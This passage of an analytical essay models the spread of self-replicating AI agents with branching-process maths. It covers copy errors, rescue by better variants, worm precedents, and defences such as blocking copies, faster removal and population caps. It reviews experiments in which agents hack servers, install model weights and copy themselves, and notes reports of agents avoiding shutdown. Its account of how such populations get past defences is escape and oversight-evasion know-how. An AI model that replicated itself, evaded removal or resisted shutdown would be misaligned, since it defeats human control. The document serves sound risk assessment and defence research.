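In the first of two proposed practices, ecological red teaming, laboratories would test in controlled environments how the success rate of hacking or of copying a model's weights changes with the number of agents. They would also estimate how many units the captured computing power could run and how quickly defenders would shut down unauthorised agents. In the second, population pacing, laboratories would increase the number of agents they deploy gradually and keep it below the estimated critical size. They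 would need a new estimate for each generation of models, since either more capable individual agents or better teamwork lowers the critical size.

Such tests would be expensive, as Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge. In their example, doubling the group from 16 to 32 agents raises the success rate only from 10% to about 12%. Testers would need about 3,300 attempts at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 270 attempts at each size, but the attempts with 256 agents alone would require about 69,000 agent runs.

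The threshold also depends on κ and μ, which testers can't determine by measuring p(N). Their values vary with how many vulnerable machines exist outside the laboratory and how quickly the owners respond, so tests in a controlled environment have to rely on assumptions about both. In the example, lowering μ/κ from 0.20 to 0.15 reduces the critical size from 463 to about 82, and raising it to 0.25 increases the critical size to about 2,900. A safety limit on the number of agents would therefore need a wide margin, even if testers had measured p(N) exactly.

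## When copies differ from their parents

A copy may start with less money than its parent, or with a weaker model or a missing password. It may also be better at hiding or earning. The population then contains several types of unit, and a single R no longer describes it.

Suppose a unit that can copy itself starts 1.5 running copies on average, but only 60% of them can copy themselves in turn. Each able unit then leaves an average of 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 able successors, so the population eventually dies out. The number of running agents still rises at first. A hundred able founders leave 150 running copies, of which 90 are able. Those 90 leave 135, and the next generation has about 122. It therefore matters whether a test stops once a copy is running or also checks that the copy can copy again.

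Even a smaller share of failures greatly reduces a lineage's chance of survival. With λ = 0.5 and μ = 1/3 per day, a founder's lineage survives 33% of the time if every copy is able to replicate, 17% of the time if 80% are, and 5% of the time if 70% are. Extinction is certain if two thirds or fewer are able to replicate.

### A table instead of a single number

Faulty copies can sometimes produce working ones. A badly configured agent may occasionally start a new agent from the original files and configure it correctly. The table gives an invented example.

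| Parent | Fully working copies it makes on average | Faulty copies it makes on average |
|---|---|---|
| Fully working | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Faulty | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A hundred fully working founders leave 90 working and 60 faulty copies. Multiplying each group by its row and adding up the columns gives the next generation, which has 93 working and 72 faulty copies. The total population over the first four generations is 150, 165, 176 and 186, and growth soon settles at about 5.8% per generation.

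That settled growth factor, 1.058, is the largest eigenvalue of the table. For a table with two types, with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is

(a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)) / 2

The largest eigenvalue plays the role of R. If it is at most 1, extinction is certain, apart from trivial cases such as every unit always making exactly one copy. If it is above 1, a lineage that can produce the growing types has some chance of surviving. Here neither type fully replaces itself, since on average a working unit makes 0.9 working copies and a faulty one makes 0.3 faulty copies. The population grows anyway because faulty units sometimes produce working ones. If they couldn't, the 0.2 would become zero and the largest eigenvalue would drop to 0.9.

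The extinction probability also depends on the founder's type, so each type has its own extinction equation, and these equations must be solved together. In the example, with constant rates, a working founder's lineage survives about 6% of the time and a faulty founder's about 2%.

### Eigen's error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen studied a similar table in 1971, when he asked how the first self-copying molecules could have kept their information. Harris (2026) reviews his model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Each type has a fitness, which is the rate at which it reproduces, and a chance of producing offspring of each other type. Multiplying each type's fitness by these chances gives a table like the one above, and after many generations the mix of types settles into fixed proportions.

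Eigen's error threshold is the copying error rate above which a population loses its fittest type. If that type reproduces σ times as fast as the others and a fraction Q of its copies are exact, it persists only if σQ > 1. For a molecule of L letters, each miscopied with probability ε, Q = (1 − ε)^L, so longer molecules need more accurate copying. Above the threshold, mutants replace the fittest type, though the population may survive without it.

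The outcome in the 0.9 example is harsher because the whole population dies out. Virologists call the equivalent in viruses lethal mutagenesis. Loverdo and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Evolutionary Invasion and Escape in the Presence of Deleterious Mutations*, note that some antiviral drugs probably work this way, by raising the mutation rate until too many new viruses carry a lethal mutation. For the population to survive, R multiplied by Q, rather than σ multiplied by Q, must be above 1.

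Eigen's limit on the length of a message doesn't apply to files, because a program can compare the copy's checksum with the original's and send the file again if even one bit is wrong. A terabyte of model weights is therefore no harder to copy exactly than a page of text.

It fits better for whatever the parent has to set up afresh. The new machine needs the right drivers and software. Credentials may expire or work from only one address. Money spent on one copy isn't available for the next, and anything the parent hasn't saved from working memory to a file is lost. If ten such things must all be right and each is right 95% of the time, about 60% of copies work. If each agent produces an average of 1.5 running copies, each item has to be right at least 96% of the time for the population to maintain its size.

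Errors also have to be inherited to build up as they do in replicating molecules. A driver that fails to install harms one copy, but the next copy starts from clean files. A false note in an agent's memory file passes to every descendant because the file is copied exactly.

Funds can run down through the generations even if no copy fails. Suppose agents have no income or running costs, and each splits its money equally between two copies. A copy needs at least $100 to start. A founder with $1,000 has two children with $500, four grandchildren with $250 and eight great-grandchildren with $125, which is too little to split, so they make no copies. An observer who watched the first three generations would measure R as 2, but the largest eigenvalue is zero because no agent makes a copy as rich as itself.

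Inaccurate copying also favours types that tolerate errors. Harris works through a version of Eigen's model in which fitness falls smoothly on either side of a peak and each copy lands a random distance from its parent. In this model, a broad, low peak can beat a tall, narrow one. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments on viruses that support it. Suppose one agent has an R of 1.3 when its set-up is exactly right but tolerates only small errors in two settings, while another has a best R of 1.15 but tolerates errors about three times as large. If the typical error is a third of what the first agent tolerates, Harris's formula gives long-run growth factors of about 0.93 for the first agent and 1.03 for the second. An agent that runs adequately on almost any rented machine might therefore outlast a more capable one that needs a particular configuration.

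### Rescue by a better variant

Variation can also save a population. In *Evolutionary dynamics of escape from biomedical intervention*, Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2003) asked how likely viruses, bacteria or cancer cells are to escape a treatment that would otherwise wipe them out. *On the inclusion of self regulating branching processes in the working paradigm* classes their model as a continuous-time branching process with several types.

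The simplest version takes a few lines. Start with n units whose R is below 1. On average they make nR copies, those copies make nR², and so on, so before dying out the population makes

n(R + R² + R³ + …) = nR/(1 − R)

copies. Suppose each copy has a small chance u of being a better variant, meaning that its own R is above 1 and that its copies inherit the improvement. Let π be the chance that such a variant's lineage survives. The expected number of surviving lineages is n·u·π·R/(1 − R). Each comes from one of many independent and unlikely chances, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that there are none is e to the power of minus that expected number. The chance of rescue is therefore

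1 − exp(−n·u·π·R/(1 − R))

Greener, in *A Deadly Selection*, gives the same factor R/(1 − R) in an example about tumours, adapted from the 2003 paper. If n = 1,000 and R = 0.8, the population makes 4,000 copies before it dies out. If each copy has a probability u = 0.001 of being a better variant, about four of them are. If each variant's lineage survives with probability π = 0.3, which under constant rates corresponds to an R of about 1.43, the expected number of surviving lineages is 1.2 and the chance of rescue is about 70%.

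| R of the declining population | Copies made before extinction, from 1,000 units | Chance of rescue | Units needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 26% | about 2,300 |
| 0.8 | 4,000 | 70% | about 580 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 93% | about 260 |
| 0.95 | 19,000 | 99.7% | about 120 |

A population just below the threshold is much less likely to die out than its R suggests, provided it's large and its copies vary. The largest eigenvalue equals the variant's own R, 1.43, whether the population has one founder or a million, so it shows only that survival is possible, not how likely it is. With a single founder whose R is 0.8, a variant rescues the population about 0.12% of the time.

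Conditions may get worse while the population waits for its variant. *Within-Host Stochastic Emergence Dynamics of Immune-Escape Mutants* studies an infection in which the immune response keeps growing, so mutants that appear later face a stronger defence. Its formula replaces the constant π with one that changes over time and adds up the chances at each point. If defenders of computer networks improved so fast that π fell by a fifth with each generation of agents, the 70% would drop to about 49%.

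The Poisson step also assumes that variants arise independently. If a company released a much better open-weight model that every unit could install, the whole population might improve in a day, and u would not describe that change correctly.

### How much variation is too much

Raising u usually produces more bad copies too. Loverdo and Lloyd-Smith cite experiments in which 20 to 40% of single-letter mutations in various viruses were lethal. In their model, a copy can improve, change fatally or stay the same.

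In that model, an unfit founder, with R below 1, always gains from a little variation, because without it the founder's line is certain to die out. For a fit founder, some variation helps if the average survival chance of the types one change away is higher than the founder's own. It can also help when that average is lower, if a large improvement is two changes away.

Under this rule, careless copying is unlikely to help a population that is already growing. Suppose there are ten fatal changes for each helpful one. Even if the helpful change made a lineage certain to survive, the average chance of survival across all eleven changes would be only 9%. With constant rates, a founder with R above 1.1 has a better chance than that without any changes, so no single improvement, however large, would make careless copying worthwhile.

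A declining population is most likely to survive with an intermediate amount of variation. Suppose the odds are still ten to one, the founder has an R of 0.8, and a better variant has an R of 2. If 1% of copies change, the founder's lineage has about a 0.2% chance of surviving. That chance peaks at about 1.5%, when roughly a quarter of copies change. With a hundred founders, the chance that at least one lineage survives is 16% at the lower rate of change and 79% at the higher one. If 55% of copies change, the chance is zero, because even the better variant then loses half its copies and its R falls to 1.

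### Agents that redesign their copies

The odds of ten to one are based on random errors, but an agent that edits its own instructions or tools isn't making changes at random. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) makes this distinction in defining recursive self-design, which requires an AI-driven process to propose the changes and excludes systems that rely on random perturbations. The definition covers prompts, memory, tools and workflow and doesn't require a system to rewrite its own weights, so even an agent made of text files could qualify.

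*Evolvable AI* argues that design will make evolution much faster. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, the paper warns that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. The two mathematical models published in 2026 take opposite approaches to whether deliberate changes would mostly be improvements.

Harris assumes almost nothing about whether the changes are improvements. In this model, each program designs its successors, people decide how much computing power each program gets, and the lines of descent form an endlessly branching tree. Fitness can fall forever because a program can design successors worse than itself. Harris finds two conditions that limit this decline.

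The weaker condition is that every program has a chance of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself. The long-run growth factor is then at least η times the program's fitness. With a fitness of 1.5 and η = 0.6, this guarantees a growth factor of only 0.9, the same product as in the first example of this section.

The stronger condition is that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only exact copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, nearly the whole population eventually gets close to the best fitness that any program in the tree can reach, because locked copies preserve each gain while other copies experiment. Locking would let replicating agents combine exact copying with exploration. Locked copies of a unit with an R of 1.5 would multiply by 1.5 per generation, however bad the experimental copies were.

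Harris's model is more favourable to the agents than reality would be, for two reasons. It tracks each type's share of the population, so a type can take over even while the population shrinks towards zero, which happens if the best reachable R is below 1. It also tracks average numbers, so a promising design can start as a millionth of a unit and grow. Real agents come in whole numbers, and a better variant that exists as a single unit will often fail before it copies itself, which is why the rescue formula includes π. A locked copy would also need its machine, money and accounts to be as reliable as its files.

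By contrast, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) assumes that changes go in the right direction. It compares three ways a population might adapt after its environment changes. In the first, natural selection acts alone, so behaviours are fixed and better-adapted units gradually outnumber the rest. This takes longer if those units are rarer at the start, and it never happens if there are none, because the model leaves out mutation. In the second, units also learn, and each generation closes a fixed share of the gap to the best behaviour and passes on the result. In the third, an agent also makes several variants of itself before learning, and an evaluator picks the best.

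Suppose learning closes a fifth of the gap per generation, and the problem is hard enough that one variant can close at most half of it. With learning alone, 80% of the gap remains after each generation. Also trying one variant each generation reduces that to about 59% on average over the long run, but trying more variants cannot reduce it below 40%.

These results concern speed and can't show whether most changes help, because in the model every variant moves towards the best behaviour and the evaluator always identifies the closest one. Lo and Zhao also find that when the evaluator has the wrong target, adding variants takes the agent to the wrong behaviour faster, and natural selection corrects the error only slowly. A rogue agent could easily have such an evaluator. If it ranked its trial copies by what they earned in their first hour, it might pick the ones whose frauds were most conspicuous.

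Even a fairly good test lets through many changes that don't help. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposed changes would help, and its test passes 90% of those and 10% of the others. About 8% of the changes that pass are improvements. That is eight times the share before testing, but the other 92% of changed copies are no better than the parent, and some are worse. The agent can tolerate this if it changes few of its copies. A population with an R of 1.2 would still keep its size on average if it changed one copy in six and every change were fatal.

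### Who does the selecting

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the distinction but argues that AI is still firmly in the breeder scenario. His main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Agents that score well on programming tests produce the next versions, and people chose the tests. The system's successes are evidence that AI systems can find improvements when someone supplies a reliable score, but they are weaker evidence about u for agents on their own, which are selected by whether they survive.

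A related limitation of most computer experiments on evolution is that the researchers set the mutation rate. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* points out that when researchers evolve neural networks, a separate algorithm usually copies them and adds mutations by rules the researchers wrote.

Both sides agree that trying to remove an escaped population would change it. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues compare incomplete containment to the heavy use of antibiotics, which favours resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks agents reproducing in the wild would probably be very hard to stamp out. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which some viruses already rewrite their own code but none has caused a true catastrophe. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues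 answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. They grant that this isn't yet a result of evolution, but say it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario.

Selection of this kind acts only on differences that already exist. If every copy is exact, the copies that survive a round of removals were merely lucky, and the next round works just as well as the last. The antibiotic comparison therefore requires u to be above zero, and its strength depends on how large u is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, criticize the distinction between breeders and ecosystems for lacking measurable thresholds, and propose a risk assessment for how evolvable a deployed system is. The rescue formula suggests that such an assessment would have to measure u, because the chance of rescue is very sensitive to it. With the other numbers as before, lowering u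 from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand cuts the chance of rescue from 70% to 11%, and raising it to one in a hundred makes rescue nearly certain.

Egg Syntax remarks that plenty of evolutionary lineages go extinct. By the same formula, how reassuring this is depends on how many agents escape. With u = 0.001 and π = 0.3, only three copies in ten thousand found an improved lineage that lasts. Ten escaped agents with an R of 0.8 therefore have a 1.2% chance of rescue, which is a good reason for calm. With a thousand such agents, rescue is more likely than not, because they make many more copies as their numbers fall.

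## Blocking copies, removing them faster and capping their number

Defenders can lower R by stopping some copies from ever working, which reduces the copying rate λ, or by removing copies sooner, which raises the death rate μ. They can also cap the total number of copies, which ends the population however high R is.

### Blocking a share of copies

Suppose defenders stop each new copy with probability s, independently of the others. The average unit then makes (1 − s)R working copies, and growth ends once s reaches

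1 − 1/R

For R = 1.5 that is one third. The table gives the share for other values of R, and how many times higher the death rate would have to be for the same effect.

| R without countermeasures | Share of copies to block | Increase in death rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.2 times |
| 1.5 | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 67% | 3 times |
| 10 | 90% | 10 times |

Blocking fewer copies than this still helps against a single escaped agent. With λ = 0.5 and μ = 1/3 per day, blocking a fifth of copies halves the chance that one founder's lineage survives, as it would if a fifth were faulty. The average population also doubles in about ten days instead of four. With a hundred founders, at least one lineage is almost certain to survive, so blocking a fifth of copies only slows growth.

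The formula applies to the fraction of copies blocked, which may be far smaller than the fraction of attempts blocked. Suppose an agent needs two days to save up for a copy, then tries once an hour until it succeeds, and failed attempts cost nothing. If defenders stop a third of its attempts, the average wait grows by half an hour and λ hardly changes. They would have to stop 96% of attempts to cut λ by a third.

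The blocked copies also have to be a random share of all copies. If one lineage in a hundred copies itself by a method the defenders' filter never detects, and its copies inherit that method, that lineage will still have an R of 1.5 even if the filter stops every other copy. Filters can also catch the same copies. Two filters that each independently catch a random half of copies together catch 75%, enough to stop a population with an R of 3. If both catch the same half, they stop only 50%, which isn't enough.

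### Removing units faster

Multiplying the death rate by some factor divides R by the same factor. At λ = 0.5, a unit makes a copy every two days on average, so defenders must shorten its average life from three days to two to bring R from 1.5 down to 1.

Defenders' removals come on top of the deaths that would happen anyway, so they need to add only λ − μ to the death rate, here 1/6 per day. That equals the population's growth rate, so the effort needed depends on how quickly the population grows as well as on R. If λ and μ were both ten times higher, blocking a third of copies would still be enough, but removal would have to add 5/3 per day to the death rate, so defenders would have to find units after about 14 hours on average instead of six days.

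Detection often takes a fairly predictable time, because someone has to notice a unit, trace it and get a host to act. Suppose defenders eventually find a share f of units, each D days after it starts, and never find the rest. Then

R = (λ/μ)(1 − f·e^(−μD))

Defenders who find every copy have about 3.3 days to remove each one, and those who find 80% have 2.6 days. If they find less than a third, no speed is enough, because even instant removal is the same as blocking that share of copies, which is too few. If each copy needs a day of set-up before it can make copies of its own, defenders who find every copy have nine days instead of 3.3.

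Blocking copies and removing them faster can bring R to the same value, but faster removal ends the population sooner. For 1,000 units with the usual rates, blocking 40% of copies or raising the death rate by two thirds brings R to 0.9. The population then takes about 155 days on average to die out with blocking and about 93 with faster removal, because copying and removal both happen faster in the second case. Either way, it makes about 9,000 more copies first. Any of these could be a better variant, which is a reason to push R well below 1.

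### Capping the total

Once a population reaches a cap on the total number of copies ever made, no unit can make another, and the remaining units stop one by one. At μ = 1/3 per day, the last of 4,096 units would stop after about 27 days on average, even if all were running when the cap took effect.

A cap on the number running at once is much weaker, because every unit that ends leaves room for a new one. The population can stay near the limit for a very long time, as it can when it runs short of machines. A cap on the number of copies each unit may make is weaker still, unless the cap is one, because even with a cap of two R can be as high as 2.

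*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) models an agent that can ask the software running it to start more agents with the same tools. Each agent makes b requests, and the software approves each one with probability p, so R = bp and the population can grow only if p is above 1/b. A simulated run counts as an escape if it reaches 100,000 agents. With b = 8, no runs escaped at R = 0.9 and 21% escaped at R = 1.1. With b = 2, 33% escaped at R = 1.1, because the number of copies per agent varies less with fewer requests.

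At R = 2, about 90% of runs escaped without a cap, and none did with a cap of 4,096 total activations. The cap prevents escape by definition, because a population that can never have more than 4,096 agents can't reach 100,000. It is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time, and at R = 3 the runs that escaped took a median of only 11 generations.

Takashita concludes that refusing requests is unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. This is a little misleading, because the refusals determine which side of the threshold the population is on. If the software approved every request, R would be b, so by the blocking formula it must refuse at least 1 − 1/b of requests to bring R down to 1. For b = 8 that is seven requests in eight, and refusing 80% would leave R at 1.6.

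The simulations reproduce standard branching-process theory, so their agreement with it provides no new evidence about real agents. They also model agents started inside a permission system that checks every request, unlike an agent that has escaped. They assume that p is constant and approvals are independent. An agent that learned how to phrase its requests to get approval would raise p, and its copies could inherit the phrasing. If a reviewer instead approved or refused all eight of an agent's requests together, R would still be 1.1, but a single founder's chance of escape would drop from about 20% to about 3%.

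### A limit on each machine

Computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine without human help, are the best real precedent for a population that defenders keep removing. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Each infected machine tried random internet addresses to find others with the same flaw.

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, treat the early spread of such a worm as a branching process. Let p now be the density of vulnerable machines, meaning the share of all possible addresses that belong to one. If each infected machine tries M addresses before someone cleans it, it infects Mp others on average, so R = Mp, and the worm is certain to die out if and only if

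M ≤ 1/p

The Code Red worm could infect about 360,000 machines out of roughly 4.3 billion addresses, so the limit is about 11,930 tries per infected machine. The Slammer worm could infect about 120,000 machines, so its limit is 35,791.

Whether the worm spreads depends on the total number of tries each infected machine makes. A machine infected with Code Red would pass the limit in 33 minutes at six tries a second, the rate Sellke and colleagues use as an illustration. Slowing every machine to one try a second, as some security tools did, would give defenders about 3.3 hours to clean each one. If they took longer, the worm would still spread.

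Sellke and colleagues propose limiting how many different addresses each machine can contact over a period of weeks. A machine that reaches the limit goes offline until someone has checked it, so nobody has to recognise the worm. With a limit of 10,000 addresses and ten machines infected at the start, there is a 99% chance under the model that fewer than 360 machines are ever infected, about 0.1% of the vulnerable ones. The outbreak sizes in a thousand simulations closely matched the model's distribution.

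In a month of traffic from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000. A limit of 5,000 addresses would have stopped none of these ordinary users, and it would probably have held a Code Red outbreak to 27 machines.

The limit works only if nearly every vulnerable machine enforces it. A machine without it that ran for a week at six tries a second would infect about 300 others while the worm was still rare. If more than about one vulnerable machine in 1,900 ignored a limit of 10,000 tries, each infected machine would infect more than one other on average, and the worm could spread.

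The safe limit also depends on how the worm searches. The model covers worms that pick addresses uniformly at random, and Sellke and colleagues leave those that favour some parts of the network for later work. If a worm's guesses were ten times as likely to hit a vulnerable machine, the safe limit would drop to about 1,190, and the limit of 10,000 would leave R at about 8. An AI agent that could work out which machines were worth trying would be hard to stop with a fixed limit of this kind.

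### A predicted R checked against data

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a branching process to self-modifying coding agents, which write their own tools and keep them in a library. For each new task, an agent looks up a few similar tools and may write a new one modelled on them. If one of those tools contains harmful code, the new one may too. The population in this model is the contaminated tools in the library, so the results don't show whether the number of running agents would grow. But they are a rare test of a predicted reproduction number against what happened in a system of AI agents.

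The prediction multiplies three measured quantities:

R = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that an agent reproduces the harmful code after looking up a contaminated entry, q is the number of times per round that agents look up a given entry, and φ is the share of new entries that stay in the library. Because the factors multiply, defenders can end the spread by making either c or q small enough. To lower c, Wu and colleagues added a standing instruction not to reproduce such code. The share of tasks that produced a contaminated entry fell from between 20% and 42%, depending on the model, to at most 1.8%. To lower q, they propose letting agents look up only entries that a trusted curator has signed. They prove that this stops the spread if agents can't forge signatures or reach unsigned entries another way.

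To compare prediction with outcome, they removed the original harmful entries and followed the contamination for five rounds.

| Model behind the agents | Predicted R | Observed growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.33 | 1.15 |
| Devstral | 6.55 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.46 |
| Gemma4 | 4.44 | 1.04 |
| MiniMax | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.30 | 0.87 |

The predicted R is above 1 for all six models, but contamination grew for only two. Wu and colleagues say the prediction overshoots by roughly tenfold, although the ratios in the table range from 1.5 to 12. They also note that it ranks DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Devstral incorrectly.

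Some of the overshoot comes from measuring growth by the share of tasks that produce a contaminated entry, which can't exceed 100%. Qwen3's share started at about 35%, so it could have grown by at most about 24% per round over five rounds, whatever the true R was. This limit can't explain the overshoot for models whose contamination declined.

Crowding is the better explanation for those. Wu and colleagues measured q by placing each contaminated entry in the original library by itself, but in the real runs, entries competed for the five places in each search. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax looked up none of their own contaminated entries in 765 tasks each. Agents that did look up such entries copied them at least as often as the originals, so c wasn't the problem.

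The predicted growth for Qwen3 implies that a defender would need to block 86% of copies. The observed growth implies 13%, though that figure is too low because the measure has a ceiling. A defender who relied on the prediction would therefore have blocked more copies than necessary. If agents gained from working together, measuring one agent alone could lead a defender to block too few.

### Worms that outlasted their countermeasures

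Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, just after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it used. In January 2009 a third of machines still lacked the patch. That month security companies, researchers and the organisations that run internet domains formed a working group, which registered or blocked the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. Apart from two slips in March, this mostly cut the worm's authors off from the infected machines.

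It didn't stop the worm from spreading. According to Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the patches came out. They attribute the peak to the worm running out of vulnerable machines. Their data come from the working group's replacements for the worm's servers, which logged every infected machine that contacted them from February 2009 to September 2014, when nearly a million machines were still infected.

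After the peak, the median country's infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to disappear. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in countries with national centres for helping people clean infected machines (p = 0.54). Only a handful of countries had such centres, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect, and internet providers may have ignored a worm that its creators no longer controlled. Even so, infections declined more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

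The same rate of decline is consistent with very different values of R. Infections fell by about 0.9% a week, which is the rate at which infected machines were cleaned or replaced minus the rate at which each one infected others. If the average machine stayed infected for ten weeks, R was about 0.91. If it stayed infected for 100 weeks, R was about 0.1, and the worm lasted because hardly anybody was removing it.

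Those two cases would call for different responses, and reinfection suggests both problems existed. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, wrote that several organisations had seen cleaned machines become infected again after a restart. Cleaning a machine without patching it raises μ but puts the machine back among the worm's targets. The group therefore built one tool to remove the worm and another to protect machines from it.

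Mozi, a botnet that spreads among home routers and digital video recorders, survived a more direct attack. In late 2023 someone, either its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced the malware with a program that ceased all network activity. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies had counted about 17,000 in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. Counts from different methods aren't strictly comparable, but the population clearly didn't collapse.

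Nobody appears to be maintaining the Mozi botnet, and it still gets into devices through the same old flaws. Infected devices keep scanning for new ones and passing the malware on, so the botnet has probably been replacing its losses without an operator. Even a large one-time removal doesn't lower R afterwards if the remaining infected devices can still find vulnerable ones.

### Where AI agents differ from worms

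A worm is small enough to fit on almost any device. Every device infected with Mozi, even a cheap router, stores the malware and passes it on. The AI models that Wu and colleagues tested are much larger, with between 22 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest takes up 44 gigabytes and the largest about 3.2 terabytes. The team ran the open models on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which home routers don't have.

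Agents that carry their own weights can therefore run on far fewer machines. If only a thousandth as many machines suited such an agent as suited Code Red, a random search would need about 12 million tries to find one. Agents wouldn't search at random, but a better search wouldn't increase the number of suitable machines.

Worms also have an advantage over AI agents because they need far less computing power. They can survive for years on computers that nobody checks. A large model takes up much of an expensive processor, so whoever pays for that processor has a reason to check what it is doing. An agent that hijacks GPUs will probably have a higher death rate than Conficker did, and one that rents them has to earn enough money to pay for them.

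A worm usually has a fixed list of ways in, so a patch permanently lowers λ on every machine that installs it. An agent that can look for another flaw may get around the patch, so the share of copies that defenders block could shrink over time even if the defenses stay the same.

Agents made of text files are closer to worms in size, but a company that hosts the model they run on sees every call and could apply something like the scan limit. Suppose setting up a working copy takes two million tokens on average. If the company checked every account before it had used that many tokens, the average account could set up fewer than one copy between checks. R would then stay below 1 as long as the checks caught the agents and no agent held several accounts. Capping the whole population would be harder, because the company would have to know which accounts belonged to the population. When agents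 run open-weight models on their own machines, no company sees their calls, so defenders can only try to block copies and remove units.

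## What has been measured in AI agents

Researchers could track Conficker's decline because infected machines kept contacting servers the researchers controlled. Nobody has yet found an escaped population of AI agents to count this way, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments on closed networks. Each experiment measures only some of the quantities that make up R.

For agents that copy themselves by trying repeatedly,

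R = a × p × w / μ

Here a is the number of attempts a unit makes per day, p is the chance that an attempt leaves a running copy, w is the share of running copies that can make copies in turn, and μ is the death rate. The copying rate λ is a × p × w. It includes w because a running copy that can't help make others doesn't count as a unit. The time an attempt takes limits a.

In most tests, the researchers set *a* themselves by giving the agent one target and one try. They also choose when to switch each copy off. This makes *p* the easiest quantity to measure, and many studies report little besides *p*.

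### One attempt, with access provided

Pan and colleagues published two early papers on self-replication, in December 2024 and March 2025. In the second, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, replicated itself in 70% of attempts. According to *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that grades models on replication and persistence, the papers also document agents that avoided shutdown and copies that made further copies.

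The main objection, which Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) raise in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, is that Pan and colleagues gave the agent direct access to the machine it had to copy itself to. An escaped agent would have to rent that machine or break into it, and the 70% figure doesn't include that step. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) object in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that such tests instruct the agent to replicate, so a high success rate doesn't show whether it would try unprompted.

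Neither objection makes the result wrong. Installing an open-weight model on a machine they already control is routine for system administrators, and by early 2025 a modest model could do it more often than not. The 70% is an estimate of p for the last part of replication.

*RepliBench*, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in April 2025, covers more of the replication process but tests its parts only separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing them on new machines, and keeping the copy running. On 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

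Scores of this kind are hard to convert into p. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries succeeds on a single try about 7% of the time. If copying took four such steps, an agent with one try at each would succeed about twice in 100,000 attempts, while an agent with up to ten tries at each would succeed about 6% of the time. The estimate of p therefore depends on how many tries the agent gets at each step, and an agent on somebody else's machine may not get ten.

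*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies by how well they support claims about dangerous properties of AI systems. Three team members rated each study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. They put autonomous replication in their weakest category, "speculative", because the two studies they considered on it pointed in opposite directions. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and the experiments of 2026 are considerably stronger.

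### Breaking in and copying again

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran more than 1,000 experiments in which an agent had to break into a server and install a complete working copy of a model there. The server had one deliberately planted weakness and no defences. A single prompt gave the agent its goal and the server's address, and nobody helped it after that. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

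Success rates varied greatly between models. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, installed a working copy in 29 of 36 runs (81%). The rate was 16% for Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, and 6% for Opus 4, from May 2025. GPT-5 failed in all 47 of its runs, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, also a third, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 47.

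The 81% isn't a rate of self-replication. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so in these runs Claude installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying itself. The new Qwen agent would then copy itself at Qwen's rate, and Claude's skill only affects how many Qwen lineages get started.

Air and colleagues then tested whether copies of Qwen3.5-122B could copy themselves. They saved the state of a server on which an agent had installed a working copy, started an agent from that saved state and gave it a new server to attack. They then repeated this with one of the resulting copies. The table shows the three rounds, with the average number of attempts a unit would have to make in its lifetime to leave one successor.

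| Round | Runs without refusal | Working copies | Success rate | Attempts needed for R = 1 | Attempts needed if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 47 | 9 | 19% | 5 | 14 |
| Its copy | 114 | 10 | 9% | 11 | 11 |
| A copy of that copy | 94 | 6 | 6% | 16 | 70 |

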